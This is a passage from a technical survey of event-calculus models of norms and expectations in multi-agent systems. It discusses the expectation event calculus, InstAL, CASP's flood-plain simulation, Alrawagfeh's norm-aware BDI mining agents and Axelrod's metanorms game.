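                   or(happ(pay), next(or(happ(pay), next(happ(pay)))))))
```

The exp_rule fluent is subject to inertia like any other. It may hold from the start, or an event may initiate it, for example when someone joins an institution or the members pass a by-law. In *Generalising Axelrod's Metanorms Game through the use of explicit domain-specific norms*, Sengupta, Cranefield and Pitt count this as an advantage over an earlier system by Alrawagfeh. The norms in that system are *initiates* rules, and someone has to edit the program to change them.

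The exp fluents are exempt from inertia. Suppose exp(next(happ(pay))) holds at time 6, so the buyer has to pay at time 7. If inertia kept this fluent unchanged at time 7, the deadline would move to time 8, then to time 9, and would never arrive. The program therefore replaces the fluent at each step with its progressed form, which at time 7 is exp(happ(pay)).

If the members repeal the payment rule at time 6, later deliveries create no expectations, but the expectation from the delivery at time 5 continues to progress because it no longer depends on the rule. In the expectation event calculus, a repeal is therefore an abrogation, which keeps a norm's past effects. A designer who wants an event to release the buyer can include that event in the formula, as the market-report rule does with cancellation.

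In Cranefield's proposal, fulfilments and violations were fluents. Sengupta and colleagues later changed them to events, each with four arguments. If the buyer in the example never pays, this event happens at time 7:

```
viol(happ(deliver),
     or(happ(pay), next(or(happ(pay), next(happ(pay))))),
     5,
     happ(pay))
```

The arguments of *viol* are the rule's condition, the original expectation, the time at which the rule created that expectation, and the part of it that was left when it failed. A fulfilment has the same form, with *fulf* in place of *viol*. A separate predicate, happensAtNarrative, marks events from the narrative, so that the program can distinguish the reported delivery from the inferred violation.

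Events are more convenient here because only events can initiate or terminate fluents. A designer can write an ordinary *initiates* rule that puts the buyer on a blacklist when the violation happens. A violation can also be the condition of another expectation rule, where an underscore stands for any value:

```
exp_rule(happ(viol(happ(deliver), _, _, _)), next(happ(fine(buyer))))
```

The violation at time 7 creates the expectation that someone will fine the buyer at time 8. If nobody does, that is a second violation, which could trigger a further rule. Without the *next*, the fine would be due at time 7, the same moment as the violation.

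A violation event has no argument for the agent at fault. Sengupta and colleagues find the culprit by searching the remaining formula for certain actions. For example, if the formula contains defect(A), A is responsible. In their rules, other agents may or may not notice the violation, and an agent that notices it is expected to punish the culprit.

The search works when the expectation is about one agent's action. It would find nobody to blame for a violation of "always quiet", and it would find two culprits if the expectation were that either Ruth or Omar would lock the door. Fornara and Colombetti's commitments always name the debtor. An expectation doesn't have to name anyone, but if violations are to be punished, the designer has to identify the responsible agent in some other way.

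### Expectations as hypotheses

Alberti and colleagues developed a different way to monitor expectations in a system called SOCS-SI, which Cranefield described in 2005 as the closest work to his own. Its rules, called *social integrity constraints*, link observed actions to positive expectations about what should happen and negative expectations about what should not. *Mapping of Deontic Operators to Abductive Expectations* (Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues, 2005) relates these expectations to the operators of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

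SOCS-SI uses *abduction*, which means reasoning from observations and rules to hypotheses. When the system observes a delivery, it adopts the hypothesis that a payment will follow, and then checks this against the events that occur. Each event and each expectation has an explicit time variable, and the rules can place limits on these variables. The payment rule, in simplified notation, would be:

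```
delivery at T  →  expect payment at T1, where T ≤ T1 and T1 ≤ T + 2
```

This is easier to read than nested *next* operators and is probably the better notation for a simple deadline. Changing the 2 to 29 gives a 30-step deadline. Cranefield's 2005 language could also express deadlines as intervals, but the expectation event calculus replaced intervals with whole time steps.

SOCS-SI tracks which expectations are pending, fulfilled or violated, but Cranefield and colleagues observe that its constraints cannot refer to this information. A rule that fines late payers could not have "the payment rule was violated" as its condition. The designer would have to describe the failure again, as a delivery with no payment in the next two steps. This is easy for a single payment, but it would be tedious for 52 weekly reports with a right to cancel.

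### Kinds of obligation and the moment they begin

Hashmi and colleagues studied obligations rather than expectations, and classified them by how they behave over time. Their work was meant for companies that need to check whether their business processes comply with the law. The last column of the table gives a possible translation into expectations, where "end" is the moment an obligation stops.

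| Type | What it requires | When a violation occurs | As an expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | X at one particular moment | at that moment | X |
| Achievement | X at least once by a deadline | at the deadline | (not deadline) until X |
| Maintenance | X at every moment while the obligation is in force | at any moment without X | X until (X and end) |
| Perdurant | X by a deadline, and still afterwards if the deadline passes | at the deadline | as for achievement, and a violation creates "eventually X" |

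An Australian code requires suppliers to acknowledge a telephone complaint immediately, which is a punctual obligation. It gives them two working days to acknowledge a complaint made by email, which is an achievement obligation. The duty to monitor a patient's blood pressure throughout an operation is a maintenance obligation.

An achievement obligation may also be *preemptive*, meaning the debtor can fulfil it before it comes into force. A customer who has paid in advance doesn't have to pay again when the invoice arrives. The designer can get the same result with an expectation rule by including "has not already paid" in its condition. Hashmi and colleagues' definition sets no limit on how early the debtor may act. If the obligation is simply to pay, a payment from last year would settle this year's invoice, so the obligation's content should identify the invoice.

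Some obligations take effect immediately, such as taking off one's shoes on entering a mosque. Hashmi and colleagues introduced a special triggering event to handle these, and a new predicate, DHoldsAt ("deontically holds at"), for the obligations that the event creates.

Sengupta and colleagues reply that the expectation event calculus needs no such predicate. An expectation rule creates its exp fluent in the very state in which the condition becomes true. The duty to acknowledge a complaint at once is:

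```
exp_rule(happ(complaint), happ(acknowledge))
```

If a complaint arrives at time 5, exp(happ(acknowledge)) holds at time 5, and the program records a violation at time 5 unless the supplier acknowledges the complaint at that same time. Expressing a delay of two steps requires two *next* operators.

The reply is sound for expectations that come from a rule already in force. But the expectation rule is an ordinary fluent, so if the supplier adopts the code at time 5, the rule holds only from time 6, and a complaint at time 5 creates no duty. The approach also isn't simpler overall, since it replaces Hashmi and colleagues' new predicate with extra axioms for progression, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge.

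Hashmi and colleagues raise a further problem, which has received less attention. If one event initiates a fluent at time 10 and another would initiate it at time 20, the second event has no effect, because the fluent already holds. This can be wrong for duties. Two customers who complain at different times should each get an acknowledgement, but a single fluent for "must acknowledge" would disappear after the first acknowledgement. Hashmi and colleagues label each obligation with the time it came into force. The four-argument events include the equivalent time for each expectation, and the exp fluent also has a four-argument version. The short version of exp, which contains only the remaining formula, would merge two duties with the same remaining formula. Even with separate times, one acknowledgement would satisfy both expectations if the formula didn't name the customer.

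Hashmi and colleagues were still working on an implementation in 2014, and gave a proof sketch only for punctual obligations. But their scheme records when a debtor has made amends, which the expectation event calculus does not. When a debtor carries out a compensating obligation, such as paying a penalty, a *compensation* event follows, and the business process can still count as compliant. The compensating obligation can have its own compensation, in case the debtor breaks it too. With expectations, a violation can create a duty to pay a fine, which the payment then fulfils, but the designer must add a rule to connect that fulfilment to the original violation. Without such a rule, a program that only counted violations of the payment rule would treat a late payer who had paid the fine the same as one who had not.

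## Roles and expectation rules in a simulated flood plain, 2013 to 2021

In the published runs of the contract net, NetBill and the auction, the designers scripted every event, so the agents had no decisions to make. Pitt and colleagues simulated agents that chose whether to take too much from a shared pool, but they first rewrote the event-calculus rules as C++ functions. *I-ABM* (Balke, De Vos and Padget, 2013) kept the rules in a logical language and connected them to a running simulation, so agents could look up the rules before acting.

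A designer can use a logical specification to prove that a set of rules is consistent, but the number of states to check grows exponentially, and human decision-making is hard to express in logic. An agent-based model can handle large numbers of agents who differ from each other, know little about the whole system and sometimes act at random, but it is poorly suited to finding contradictions in the rules. Balke and colleagues wanted to check the rules with a logical specification and study people's reactions to them with an agent-based model.

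### InstAL and the event calculus

Balke and colleagues used InstAL, a language for specifying institutions. As Padget, Elakehal and colleagues explain in *InstAL* (2016), it derives from the event calculus, the situation calculus and an action language called A. It has fluents, inertia, and rules for initiating and terminating fluents. It also has *generation rules*, which state what an agent's physical act counts as within the institution. These three rules come from Balke and colleagues' example, in which agents make contracts to buy and sell. The events have shorter names here, and S stands for a seller, B for a buyer and R for a round:

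```
agree(S, B, R)
    generates contract_made(S, B, R)

contract_made(S, B, R)
    terminates perm(contract_made(S1, B, R1)),
               perm(contract_made(S, B2, R2))

viol(contract_made(S, B, R))
    generates buyer_violation(S1, B, R1)
    if contract(S1, B, R1)
```

The top rule treats an agreement between two agents as a contract. The middle rule then withdraws the buyer's permission to buy from anyone else and the seller's permission to sell to anyone else. If the buyer still buys from another seller, the last rule treats that purchase as a violation of the earlier contract.

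For each event it observes, the program derives the institutional events that follow, leaving out any that lack institutional power. It adds a violation event for each event that occurred without permission and for each obligation whose deadline has just arrived. It then applies the *initiates* and *terminates* rules to all these events together to get the next state.

| | Event calculus, as in the contract net | InstAL |
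|---|---|---|
| Power | the designer makes it a condition of each effect | the program checks it before an institutional event occurs |
| Forbidden act | the designer defines what counts as a breach | the program adds a violation event |
| Obligation | the designer writes the test for a missed deadline | each obligation names an act, a deadline and a violation event |
| Time | several events can share a time point | each observed event is one step |
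| Calculation | the program searches the narrative | the program derives each state from the one before |

InstAL orders all observed events, so two neighbours who move house on the same day have to move one after the other. If Omar's appointment were reported late, InstAL would also have to recompute every state after the appointment, whereas in the event calculus the secretary could add it to the record at any time.

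InstAL runs on *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for every set of statements that satisfies the rules and contains nothing the rules do not support. Each answer set is one possible history of the institution. If the designer supplies no events, the solver generates all histories of a given length, and the designer can add constraints to select those of interest, such as histories that end in a violation. If the designer supplies an event for every step, only one history remains. The same program can therefore search for faults, as the Causal Calculator did for the contract net, and follow a simulation as it runs. The number of unconstrained histories is exponential in the number of events, so the searches suit small cases.

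InstAL has no syntax for roles. A designer can write a fluent such as roleOf(alice, bidder), but Padget and colleagues admit that changing an agent's powers and permissions along with its role is cumbersome without extra machinery. In their example, a call for tenders gives every current bidder the power and permission to bid, and these persist by inertia. Unless the designer adds rules for each case, an agent that becomes a bidder later doesn't get them, and an agent that gives up the role still has them. The contract net had the same fault, which Artikis and Sergot avoided in NetBill by deriving powers from current roles.

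### Fines for broken contracts

The agents in Balke and colleagues' simulation run on Jason, a platform for programming agents in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. A component called the *institutional monitor* connects them to the rules. When an agent acts, the monitor translates the act into an InstAL event, gives it to the solver along with the current state, and stores the resulting state. Agents can query the monitor to find out which rules apply to them, whether they may do something, and what would happen if they did, but they can also ignore the monitor.

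In the experiment, 100 agents trade for 500 rounds. Chance determines who buys, who sells and who meets whom. Prices run from 50 to 140 in steps of 10. A contract counts as honoured after five rounds, but until then either party may break it by accepting a better offer. An agent weighs the extra profit against the risk of a fine, which it judges partly from its own past gains and penalties. At the end of each round, the monitor fines up to a fixed number of violators, chosen at random.

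Balke and colleagues tried eight fines, from 10 to 200, and seven limits on the number of violators fined per round, from 1 to 20. They ran each of the 56 combinations 50 times, for a total of 2,800 runs. In all of them, cheating peaked shortly after the first round, because nobody had paid a fine yet, and changed little after round 150.

| Fine | Violators fined per round | Cheating in the long run |
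|---|---|---|
| 10 | any number tested | no reduction |
| 25 | up to 8 | visible reduction |
| 150 or 200 | up to 3, 5 or 8 | hardly any cheating |
| any level tested | 1 or 2 | little reduction |

A fine of 10 could not deter cheating, since every better offer is worth at least 10. Eight fines of 25 and one fine of 200 both cost the violators 200 per round in total, but the eight small fines visibly reduced cheating and the single large one did little. According to Balke and colleagues, this is because most violators learn that cheating goes unpunished when the monitor fines only one agent. This effect depends on how they programmed the agents. Agents that knew the true odds of being fined and multiplied them by the fine would have judged the two policies equal.

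Cheating also increased when agents did not query the monitor, because they might not realise that a second contract would be a violation. This is an early sign that it matters whether simulated agents can consult the rules, but Balke and colleagues mention it only as a side effect and give no figures.

The experiment makes little use of the institution's other features. An agent can break a contract only by making another one, so no agent simply fails to pay. The fine is in the monitor's Java code, not in the InstAL rules. "Buyer" and "seller" are just positions in an event, reassigned at random every round, so no agent takes up or leaves a role, or has lasting duties because of one.

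### A platform with roles built in

Roles play a larger part in the Collective Action Simulation Platform (CASP), which Cranefield and two colleagues presented in 2019. Sengupta and colleagues describe it as an extension of Repast Simphony, a Java toolkit for agent-based simulation. CASP adds a discrete event calculus written in Prolog, including the expectation rules that Cranefield proposed in 2013. The Java program runs the agents, and the Prolog program records the narrative and computes which fluents and expectations hold.

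An agent joins an institution, or takes up, changes or drops a role, by adding an event to the narrative. When CASP detects such an event, it loads the rules for the agent's current roles into the agent's own rule engine. The conditions of these rules can refer to event calculus fluents and to the agent's own Java variables. At the start of a simulation step, the rule engine lists the actions relevant to the agent's role in the present situation. Code written for the scenario then chooses one of them.

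A role rule only adds an action to the list and, unlike an *initiates* rule, does not change any fluent. Designers can also label time points, for instance as "receive income" or "choose location", so that a rule applies only at the right stage of a round.

The list makes it harder for an agent to step outside its role. A NetBill consumer could send a price quote, though it would have no effect, whereas a CASP agent considers only actions that its role rules generate. This amounts to regimentation, even though the event calculus could represent the forbidden act. To study agents who exceed their authority, a designer has to include the unauthorized actions in the role's list.

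All agents in CASP query the same record, so they have the same information about who holds which role and what the rules are. Sileno, Boer and Van Engers, in *The Institutional Stance in Agent-based Simulations*, prefer to put a model of the institution inside each agent. An agent can then misunderstand the rules, or follow two institutions that conflict. Their preliminary implementation in Jason includes models of a sale and of the myth in which Achilles tries to avoid the Trojan War. CASP's shared record is simpler, and suits a scenario in which everyone has heard the same government announcement.

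### Why a kind government can make everyone worse off

Sengupta and colleagues used CASP to model a scenario from Klein's *The microfoundations of rules vs. discretion* (1990). Citizens can live on a river plain, where water is easy to get but floods occur, or on a plateau, which stays dry. The government wants to maximise the citizens' total utility.

Each citizen's utility is a logarithmic function of wealth and house value, so an extra unit of money is worth more to someone who has little. If two citizens have 100 and 50 units, the sum of their logarithms is the logarithm of 100 × 50 = 5,000. Moving 25 units from the richer to the poorer raises the sum to the logarithm of 75 × 75 = 5,625. The government therefore does best after a flood by taxing people on the plateau and compensating people on the plain.

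The citizens know this before they choose where to live. If the government is free to decide, which Klein calls discretion, anyone on the plain can count on help from anyone on the plateau. The government could instead commit to a rule of never paying compensation, and would then have no reason to tax the plateau.

The table gives one citizen's payoff for each choice, using the figures that Sengupta and colleagues take from Klein, multiplied by 1,000. These figures depend on Klein's assumptions about income, house values, flood probability and flood damage.

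| Citizen lives on | Discretion, neighbour on plateau | Discretion, neighbour on plain | No-compensation rule, neighbour on plateau | No-compensation rule, neighbour on plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 365 | 290 | 365 | 365 |
| Plain | 418 | 333 | 333 | 333 |

Under discretion, the citizens are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Living on the plateau is cooperating and living on the plain is defecting. If the neighbour lives on the plateau, a citizen gets 418 on the plain and 365 on the plateau. If the neighbour lives on the plain, a citizen gets 333 on the plain and only 290 on the plateau, because of the tax. Both citizens therefore choose the plain and get 333 each, when they could have had 365 each. Neither receives compensation, since nobody is left on the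 plateau to tax.

When both citizens live on the plain, neither would gain by moving alone. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which each player's choice is the best response to the others'. Under the no-compensation rule, a citizen's payoff is 365 on the plateau and 333 on the plain whatever the neighbour does, so the equilibrium is for both to live on the plateau.

The government's payoff is the sum of the citizens' payoffs. It gets 666 when both live on the plain and 730 when both live on the plateau. If only one lives on the plain, the total is 708 with compensation and 698 without. A government that has promised not to pay would therefore want to break its promise if somebody settled on the plain anyway, since keeping it would lower its payoff by 10. But the government gains 64 if the promise leads both citizens to live on the plateau rather than the plain.

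Sengupta and colleagues describe the move to the plateau as cooperation, which is accurate only in the discretionary game, where a citizen on the plateau gives up a private advantage. With the rule in force, the plateau is the better place to live, even for a selfish citizen. The announcement removes the dilemma, so the model does not show citizens cooperating in spite of one. Klein also suggested leaving the government its discretion and applying the usual remedies for a prisoner's dilemma to the citizens. Sengupta and colleagues follow this suggestion in a version with a norm against living on the plain and punishment for breaking it.

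### Two institutions and four roles

In the CASP model, the government and the citizens each have an institution of their own.

| Institution | Role | Actions open to the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Government | rule-based regime | none |
| Government | discretionary regime | tax and compensate |
| Citizens | plateau-dweller | receive income, stay or change role, consume |
| Citizens | plain-dweller | receive income, stay or change role, repair, consume |

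The government's roles are policies. Treating them as roles lets the designer use the same mechanism for both kinds of agent. The government adopts a policy by joining its institution in the corresponding role.

In each round, citizens first receive income and choose where to live, taking their houses with them. A flood then occurs with a fixed probability. If it does and the government has discretion, the government taxes and compensates. Finally, citizens repair any damage and consume their remaining money.

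Citizens move by changing roles. With the names shortened, the clauses are:

```
initiates(change_role(A, citizens, _, plain_dweller), location(A, plain), T)
    ← holdsAt(member(A, citizens), T)

initiates(change_role(A, citizens, _, plateau_dweller), location(A, plateau), T)
    ← holdsAt(member(A, citizens), T)
```

The underscore stands for the old role, which can be any role. The role and the location are separate fluents because the role determines which actions the rule engine proposes and the location determines who gets flooded. Sengupta and colleagues do not print the clause that ends the old location, but the model needs one. Without it, a citizen who moved from the plain to the plateau would be in both places, and the next flood would damage a house that was no longer on the plain.

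These are the clauses for flood damage, with some names changed:

```
initiates(flood, damage(A, Loss), T)
    ← holdsAt(location(A, plain), T)
      ∧ not holdsAt(damage(A, _), T)
      ∧ flood_loss(Loss)

initiates(flood, damage(A, Total), T)
    ← holdsAt(damage(A, Old), T)
      ∧ house_value(Value)
      ∧ flood_loss(Loss)
      ∧ Total = min(Old + Loss, Value)

terminates(flood, damage(_, _), _)
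```

If a flood does 30 units of damage and a house is worth 50, the damage to a previously undamaged house rises to 30 after one flood. If the owner makes no repairs, it rises to 50 after the next flood, because damage cannot exceed the house's value. The last clause removes the old damage figure.

Only the top clause checks where the citizen lives. Suppose a flood damages a citizen's house on the plain, and the citizen moves to the plateau without repairing it. The next flood matches the middle clause and damages the house again, even though it is now on the plateau. Adding a location condition to the middle clause would fix this, but the *terminates* clause would then need the same condition, or the flood would repair the house.

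The *terminates* clause also covers the new damage figure, since the underscores match any citizen and any amount. The flood therefore initiates and terminates the same fluent at the same moment, a conflict that the condition A ≠ B prevented in the committee's rules. The clauses work only in a version of the calculus where initiation takes precedence over termination. Under Artikis and Sergot's axioms, no damage fluent would hold after a flood.

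Similarly, income and compensation replace the wealth fluent with one with a higher value, a tax replaces it with one with a lower value, and consumption sets wealth to zero.

### From the government's role to the citizens' choice

The government's promise takes the form of an expectation rule:

```
initiates(join(government_agent, government, rule_based),
          exp_rule(damage(A, _), not(happ(compensate(A, _)))), _)
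```

When the government joins its institution in the rule-based role, it creates a rule that any citizen who has damage is expected to receive no compensation. Joining in the discretionary role creates no such rule.

At the start of the simulation, each citizen checks whether this rule exists. If it does, the citizen concludes that the game has its equilibrium on the plateau, and otherwise on the plain. The model stores the equilibrium as a second expectation rule, which applies at the "choose location" step and creates an expectation about where each citizen will live. To decide where to live, a citizen looks up all these expectations and picks the most common location.

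The following table traces one round with a flood for two citizens who follow these rules.

| Step | Government in the rule-based role | Government in the discretionary role |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | no-compensation rule holds; expected location is the plateau | no such rule; expected location is the plain |
| Receive income | both citizens' wealth rises | both citizens' wealth rises |
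| Choose location | both choose the plateau | both choose the plain |
| Flood | no damage | damage to both houses |
| Government's turn | no actions available | nobody on the plateau to tax |
| Repair | nothing to repair | both repair their houses |
| Consume | both spend what they have | both spend what is left |

Sengupta and colleagues report cooperation under the rule-based government and defection under the discretionary one. They don't give the number of agents or runs, the flood probability or any measurements of wealth, so the result shows only that the mechanism works as designed. Balke and colleagues used a much simpler institution but reported quantities that readers can compare across 56 settings.

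The result also follows almost directly from the set-up. The designers worked out the Nash equilibrium of each game beforehand and put it into the expectation rule, and the citizens did what the rule led them to expect. Since every expectation comes from the same rule, the most common location is the only one, however many citizens there are. If the designers had entered "plateau" in the discretionary game, the citizens would have lived on the plateau, against their own interests.

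Citizens lose money in floods, pay for repairs and consume the rest, but neither their wealth nor anything else that happens during the simulation affects where they choose to live in the next round. If someone set the probability of a flood to zero, citizens under the rule-based government would still avoid the plain unless the designers also recalculated the payoffs. Sengupta and colleagues do not plan to rely on the Nash equilibrium in general. They suggest that citizens could learn the expected location from observation or get it as advice from other agents. The simulation could then test whether citizens with no knowledge of the payoffs would settle on the plateau.

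### How long the promise lasts

In the traced round, the no-compensation rule is never triggered, because nobody under the rule-based government lives on the plain and no house is damaged. The citizens only check that the rule exists. A true-or-false fluent called *no_bailouts* would have led to the same choices.

To illustrate the rule, Sengupta and colleagues suppose that citizen 1 is on the plain after all when the flood comes. The resulting expectation is not(happ(compensate(A, _))), where A is citizen 1. It contains no *next*, *always* or *never*, so it concerns a single time point. If the government pays nothing at that time point, the expectation is fulfilled and disappears.

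The promise lasts longer than that only because its condition, the damage fluent, persists by inertia. As long as the fluent holds, the rule creates a new expectation at every time point. Suppose each step of the round takes one time point, the flood comes at time 3, and a repair ends the damage.

| Time | Step | Does citizen 1 have damage? | Would compensation be a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
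| 3 | flood | not yet | no |
| 4 | government's turn | yes | yes |
| 5 | citizen 1 repairs the house | yes | yes |
| 6 | citizen 1 consumes | no | no |

The rule covers the government's turn, the time that matters in Klein's scenario. But a government that waited until time 6 could refund the cost of the repair without violating anything. Citizens who foresaw this would have the same reason to live on the plain as they would under discretion. The program would also record two fulfilments of a single promise, one at time 4 and one at time 5, and more if the citizen put off the repair.

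Replacing *not* with *never* would close the gap, but one payment at time 6 would then count as two violations, and the program could never record that the government had kept its promise. A designer could tie the promise to the flood instead of the damage, and end it when the next round begins:

```
exp_rule(happ(flood) ∧ location(A, plain),
         not(happ(compensate(A, _))) until @receive_income)
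```

Here @receive_income is true at time points labelled receive_income. Each flood creates one expectation for each citizen on the plain. A payment before the next round violates that expectation once, and if no payment comes, the program records one fulfilment.

The government in the model cannot break its promise, because the rule-based role has no actions. Sengupta and colleagues note that the event calculus would detect a violation if compensation took place, but that the simulation did not use this. A designer could make a violation possible by letting the government switch from the rule-based role to the discretionary one after the citizens have chosen where to live. With the clauses as printed, the expectation rule would persist by inertia, so a payment at time 4 would correctly count as a broken promise. The opposite switch would not work, because the clause creates an expectation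 rule only when the government joins the institution.

Sengupta and colleagues describe how citizens who detect a violation could conclude that they are playing the discretionary game after all, change the rule about the expected location, and move to the plain at the next opportunity. The government's reputation would then depend on its conduct, unlike in the present model. The wording of the promise would also matter, because under the rule as printed, a government that always paid at time 6 would never cause a violation. Citizens who watched only for violations would stay on the plateau while their neighbours on the plain collected the money.

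## Agents that predict violations before they act, 2013 to 2025

Sengupta and colleagues programmed the flood plain's citizens to avoid violations wherever they could. But an agent that can predict which of its options would break a norm can also choose to break it if the gain seems worth the penalty. In the thesis *Using Event Calculus for Normative Reasoning of BDI agents*, Alrawagfeh (2015) lets agents with beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) make this calculation by trying out each plan on a copy of their beliefs. The thesis builds on a 2013 conference paper.

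### Trying out a plan before adopting it

Alrawagfeh's agents run on Jason, like those in Balke and colleagues' market, and have a library of ready-made plans for each goal. In the main example they collect gold and silver and take it to depots. The norms are event-calculus rules that turn a violation into a penalty. Two of them are, with small changes of notation:

```
initiatesAt(drop(gold, silver_depot), fPun(1, 5), T1, T2)
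    ← happensAt(drop(gold, silver_depot), T1) ∧ T1 ≤ T2

initiatesAt(pick(gold), oPun(1, 20), T1, T4)
    ← happensAt(pick(gold), T1) ∧ happensAt(drop(gold, _), T2)
      ∧ happensAt(pick(gold), T3)
      ∧ not between(pick(silver), T2, T3)
      ∧ T1 < T2 ∧ T2 < T3 ∧ T3 ≤ T4
```

The fluent fPun(1, 5) means that the agent has broken prohibition 1, against leaving gold in the silver depot, and faces a penalty of 5. The other rule obliges an agent that has delivered gold to collect silver before it picks up more gold. The fluent oPun records the penalty of 20 for failing to do so, and oRew records the reward of 10 for complying. The predicate *initiatesAt* has one argument for the time of the event and another for the time of its effect, so a penalty can follow at once or after a delay.

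Before adopting a plan, the agent copies its beliefs and adds the plan's actions to the copy, one per time point, as if it had already performed them. It then runs the event calculus on the copy and computes:

```
net value = value of the goal + rewards − penalties
```

The agent discards every plan whose net value is zero or less and adopts the best of the rest. Collecting gold is worth 10, which gives these values for the four plans in the library:

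| Plan | Rewards | Penalties | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take gold to the silver depot | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2. Take gold to the gold depot | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3. Take gold to the gold depot, then silver to the silver depot | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 4. Take gold to the gold depot twice in a row | 0 | 20 | −10 |

The agent chooses plan 3. If plan 1 were its only option, it would put the gold in the wrong depot and accept the penalty, because the net value is still positive.

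An agent can detect some violations only if it also considers what it has done before. Alrawagfeh gives the example of a driver who loses their licence after running three red lights. A plan that includes running one red light looks harmless unless the driver counts the earlier two. In the mine, plan 2 breaks no norm the first time, but carrying it out twice in a row breaks the obligation to collect silver. The agent can therefore include its previous plan in the calculation.

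The printed rules don't quite produce the value of 20 that Alrawagfeh gives for plan 3. The reward rule, like the penalty rule, applies only when the agent picks up gold a second time, so plan 3 on its own is worth 10, the same as plan 2. If the agent includes its previous plan in the calculation, the reward for plan 3 goes to whichever plan comes next. An agent that has just finished plan 3 would then value plans 2 and 3 equally, at 20. Because it looks only one plan ahead, it could choose plan 2 and then be stuck, since all four plans begin by picking up gold, which would now lower a plan's value by 20.

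In the test, five agents competed for 20 pieces of gold and 20 of silver. One used Alrawagfeh's method, one chose plans at random from the same library, and the other three took whatever they found. Over ten repetitions, the agent that used the method earned more on average than the one that chose at random. Together these two collected only 11 of the 40 pieces, because the other three spent no time choosing between plans. Random choice is a weak baseline, and a comparison with an agent that ignored the norms would have been more informative.

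### Acting under norms that the agent doesn't know

Acts are forbidden by default in the contract net and permitted by default in Fornara and Colombetti's model. Alrawagfeh adds a third possibility, that an agent new to a society may not know whether an act is allowed. Permissions therefore need their own rules, and a fluent called pRew counts how many of a plan's actions the agent knows to be permitted. If two plans have the same net value, the agent prefers the one with more actions it knows to be permitted, which Alrawagfeh calls the "safest".

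To test this, Alrawagfeh added a fifth plan, in which the agent takes both gold and silver to the gold depot. The mine already had a norm against leaving silver there, with a penalty of 15, but in this test only a monitoring agent knew about it. The two competing agents valued plans 3 and 5 at 20 each. One chose between them at random, so it would lose an average of 7.5 per plan if it chose plan 5 half the time. The other knew that it was permitted to put silver in the silver depot, and always chose plan 3. It collected less gold and silver because the extra reasoning took time, but its total utility was higher. The result depends on the permissions being relevant to the hidden norm, since a permission that favoured plan 5 would have made the agent incur the penalty every time.

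Alrawagfeh also studied how a newcomer can learn the norms of a simulated restaurant that prohibits littering, smoking and yelling. The newcomer watches for sanctions, guesses which act caused them, and checks the guess with other customers. In one test, half of the customers had no concept of a norm and could not answer questions about one. The newcomer instead asked whether they would perform the act as a task, using a call for proposals as in the contract net. It needed an average of about 43 observed events to identify the three prohibitions, compared with about 166 when it asked about norms directly.

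The thesis does not connect its two halves. The mining agents started with norms written as event-calculus rules, and Alrawagfeh left for future work a component that would write such rules from an agent's observations.

### Storing norms as rules or as fluents

With Alrawagfeh's representation, if the mine lifts its ban on leaving gold in the silver depot, someone has to delete a rule from each agent's beliefs. Sengupta and colleagues object to this. After the deletion, an agent that re-examined its earlier conduct would also no longer find any violation of the ban.

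In the expectation event calculus, the ban would be an exp_rule fluent, which an event can initiate or terminate. The narrative then records when the ban began and ended, and the program can check each act against the norms in force at the time.

The objection applies to Alrawagfeh's rules more than to effect rules in general. Di Bello had already made legal rules depend on whether an article was active, and a similar condition could switch a penalty rule on and off. But the designer would still have to write every possible norm beforehand, whereas an event can introduce an exp_rule with new content.

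Repeal is more complicated than adoption, even with fluents, because ending an exp_rule leaves existing expectations in place. A ban of the form "never leave gold in the silver depot" would therefore still bind the miners after its repeal. Replacing *never* with *not* solves the problem if the rule's condition is a lasting fact such as membership. The rule then creates a new expectation at each time point and stops doing so when the ban ends.

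Sengupta and colleagues also point out that Alrawagfeh represents punishments and rewards but not the violations themselves. This works in a mine where every violation has a fixed penalty, but it would not work in a society where the penalty depends on who saw the act and whether they chose to respond, as in the games that Sengupta and colleagues went on to model.

### Axelrod's norms game and metanorms game

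The political scientist Robert Axelrod published the two games in 1986 to study how a norm can survive when enforcing it harms the enforcer. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo 2005) describes them in detail. Each of 20 agents has two traits. *Boldness* is its tendency to defect, and *vengefulness* is the probability that it punishes a defector it has seen. Each trait takes one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

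In every round, each agent gets one opportunity to defect, with a randomly chosen probability S that any given other agent will see it. The agent knows S, and defects if its boldness is greater. The payoffs are:

| Act | Payoff to the agent who acts | Payoff to others |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 3 | −1 for each other agent |
| Punish a defector | −2 | −9 for the defector |
| Punish an agent who failed to punish (metanorms game only) | −2 | −9 for that agent |

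One defection therefore costs the group 16 in total, since the defector gains 3 and the other 19 agents lose 1 each. If the others have an average vengefulness of V, the defector can expect to gain

```
3 − 9 × 19 × S × V
```

Defecting is worthwhile only if S is below about 12% when vengefulness is 1/7, or below 2% when vengefulness is 1.

The norms game is weak because a punisher loses 2 and gains nothing that the others don't also gain. In the metanorms game, when an agent sees a defection and lets it pass, each of the 18 agents other than the defector may see it do so, with the same probability S. Letting the defection pass then has an expected loss of 9 × 18 × S × V, compared with 2 for punishing. At a vengefulness V of 1/7, an agent loses less by punishing whenever S is above about 9%. If nobody is vengeful, however, nobody punishes the non-punishers, and the metanorm has no effect.

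After four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Agents whose payoff is at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those whose payoff is at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Each trait is stored as three bits, and each bit has a 1% chance of flipping during copying.

Axelrod ran the norms game five times for 100 generations and concluded that the norm would usually collapse, with high boldness and low vengefulness. He wrote that the metanorms game "can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough". Galan and Izquierdo reprogrammed both games and ran them for much longer. They agreed with Axelrod about the norms game, but found that with his parameters, metanorms fail to prevent defection most of the time in the long run. Mutation can eventually move the population from any combination of traits to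 any other, so the initial conditions stop mattering. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) also investigates how norms collapse when the model runs for longer.

### Three norms as expectation rules

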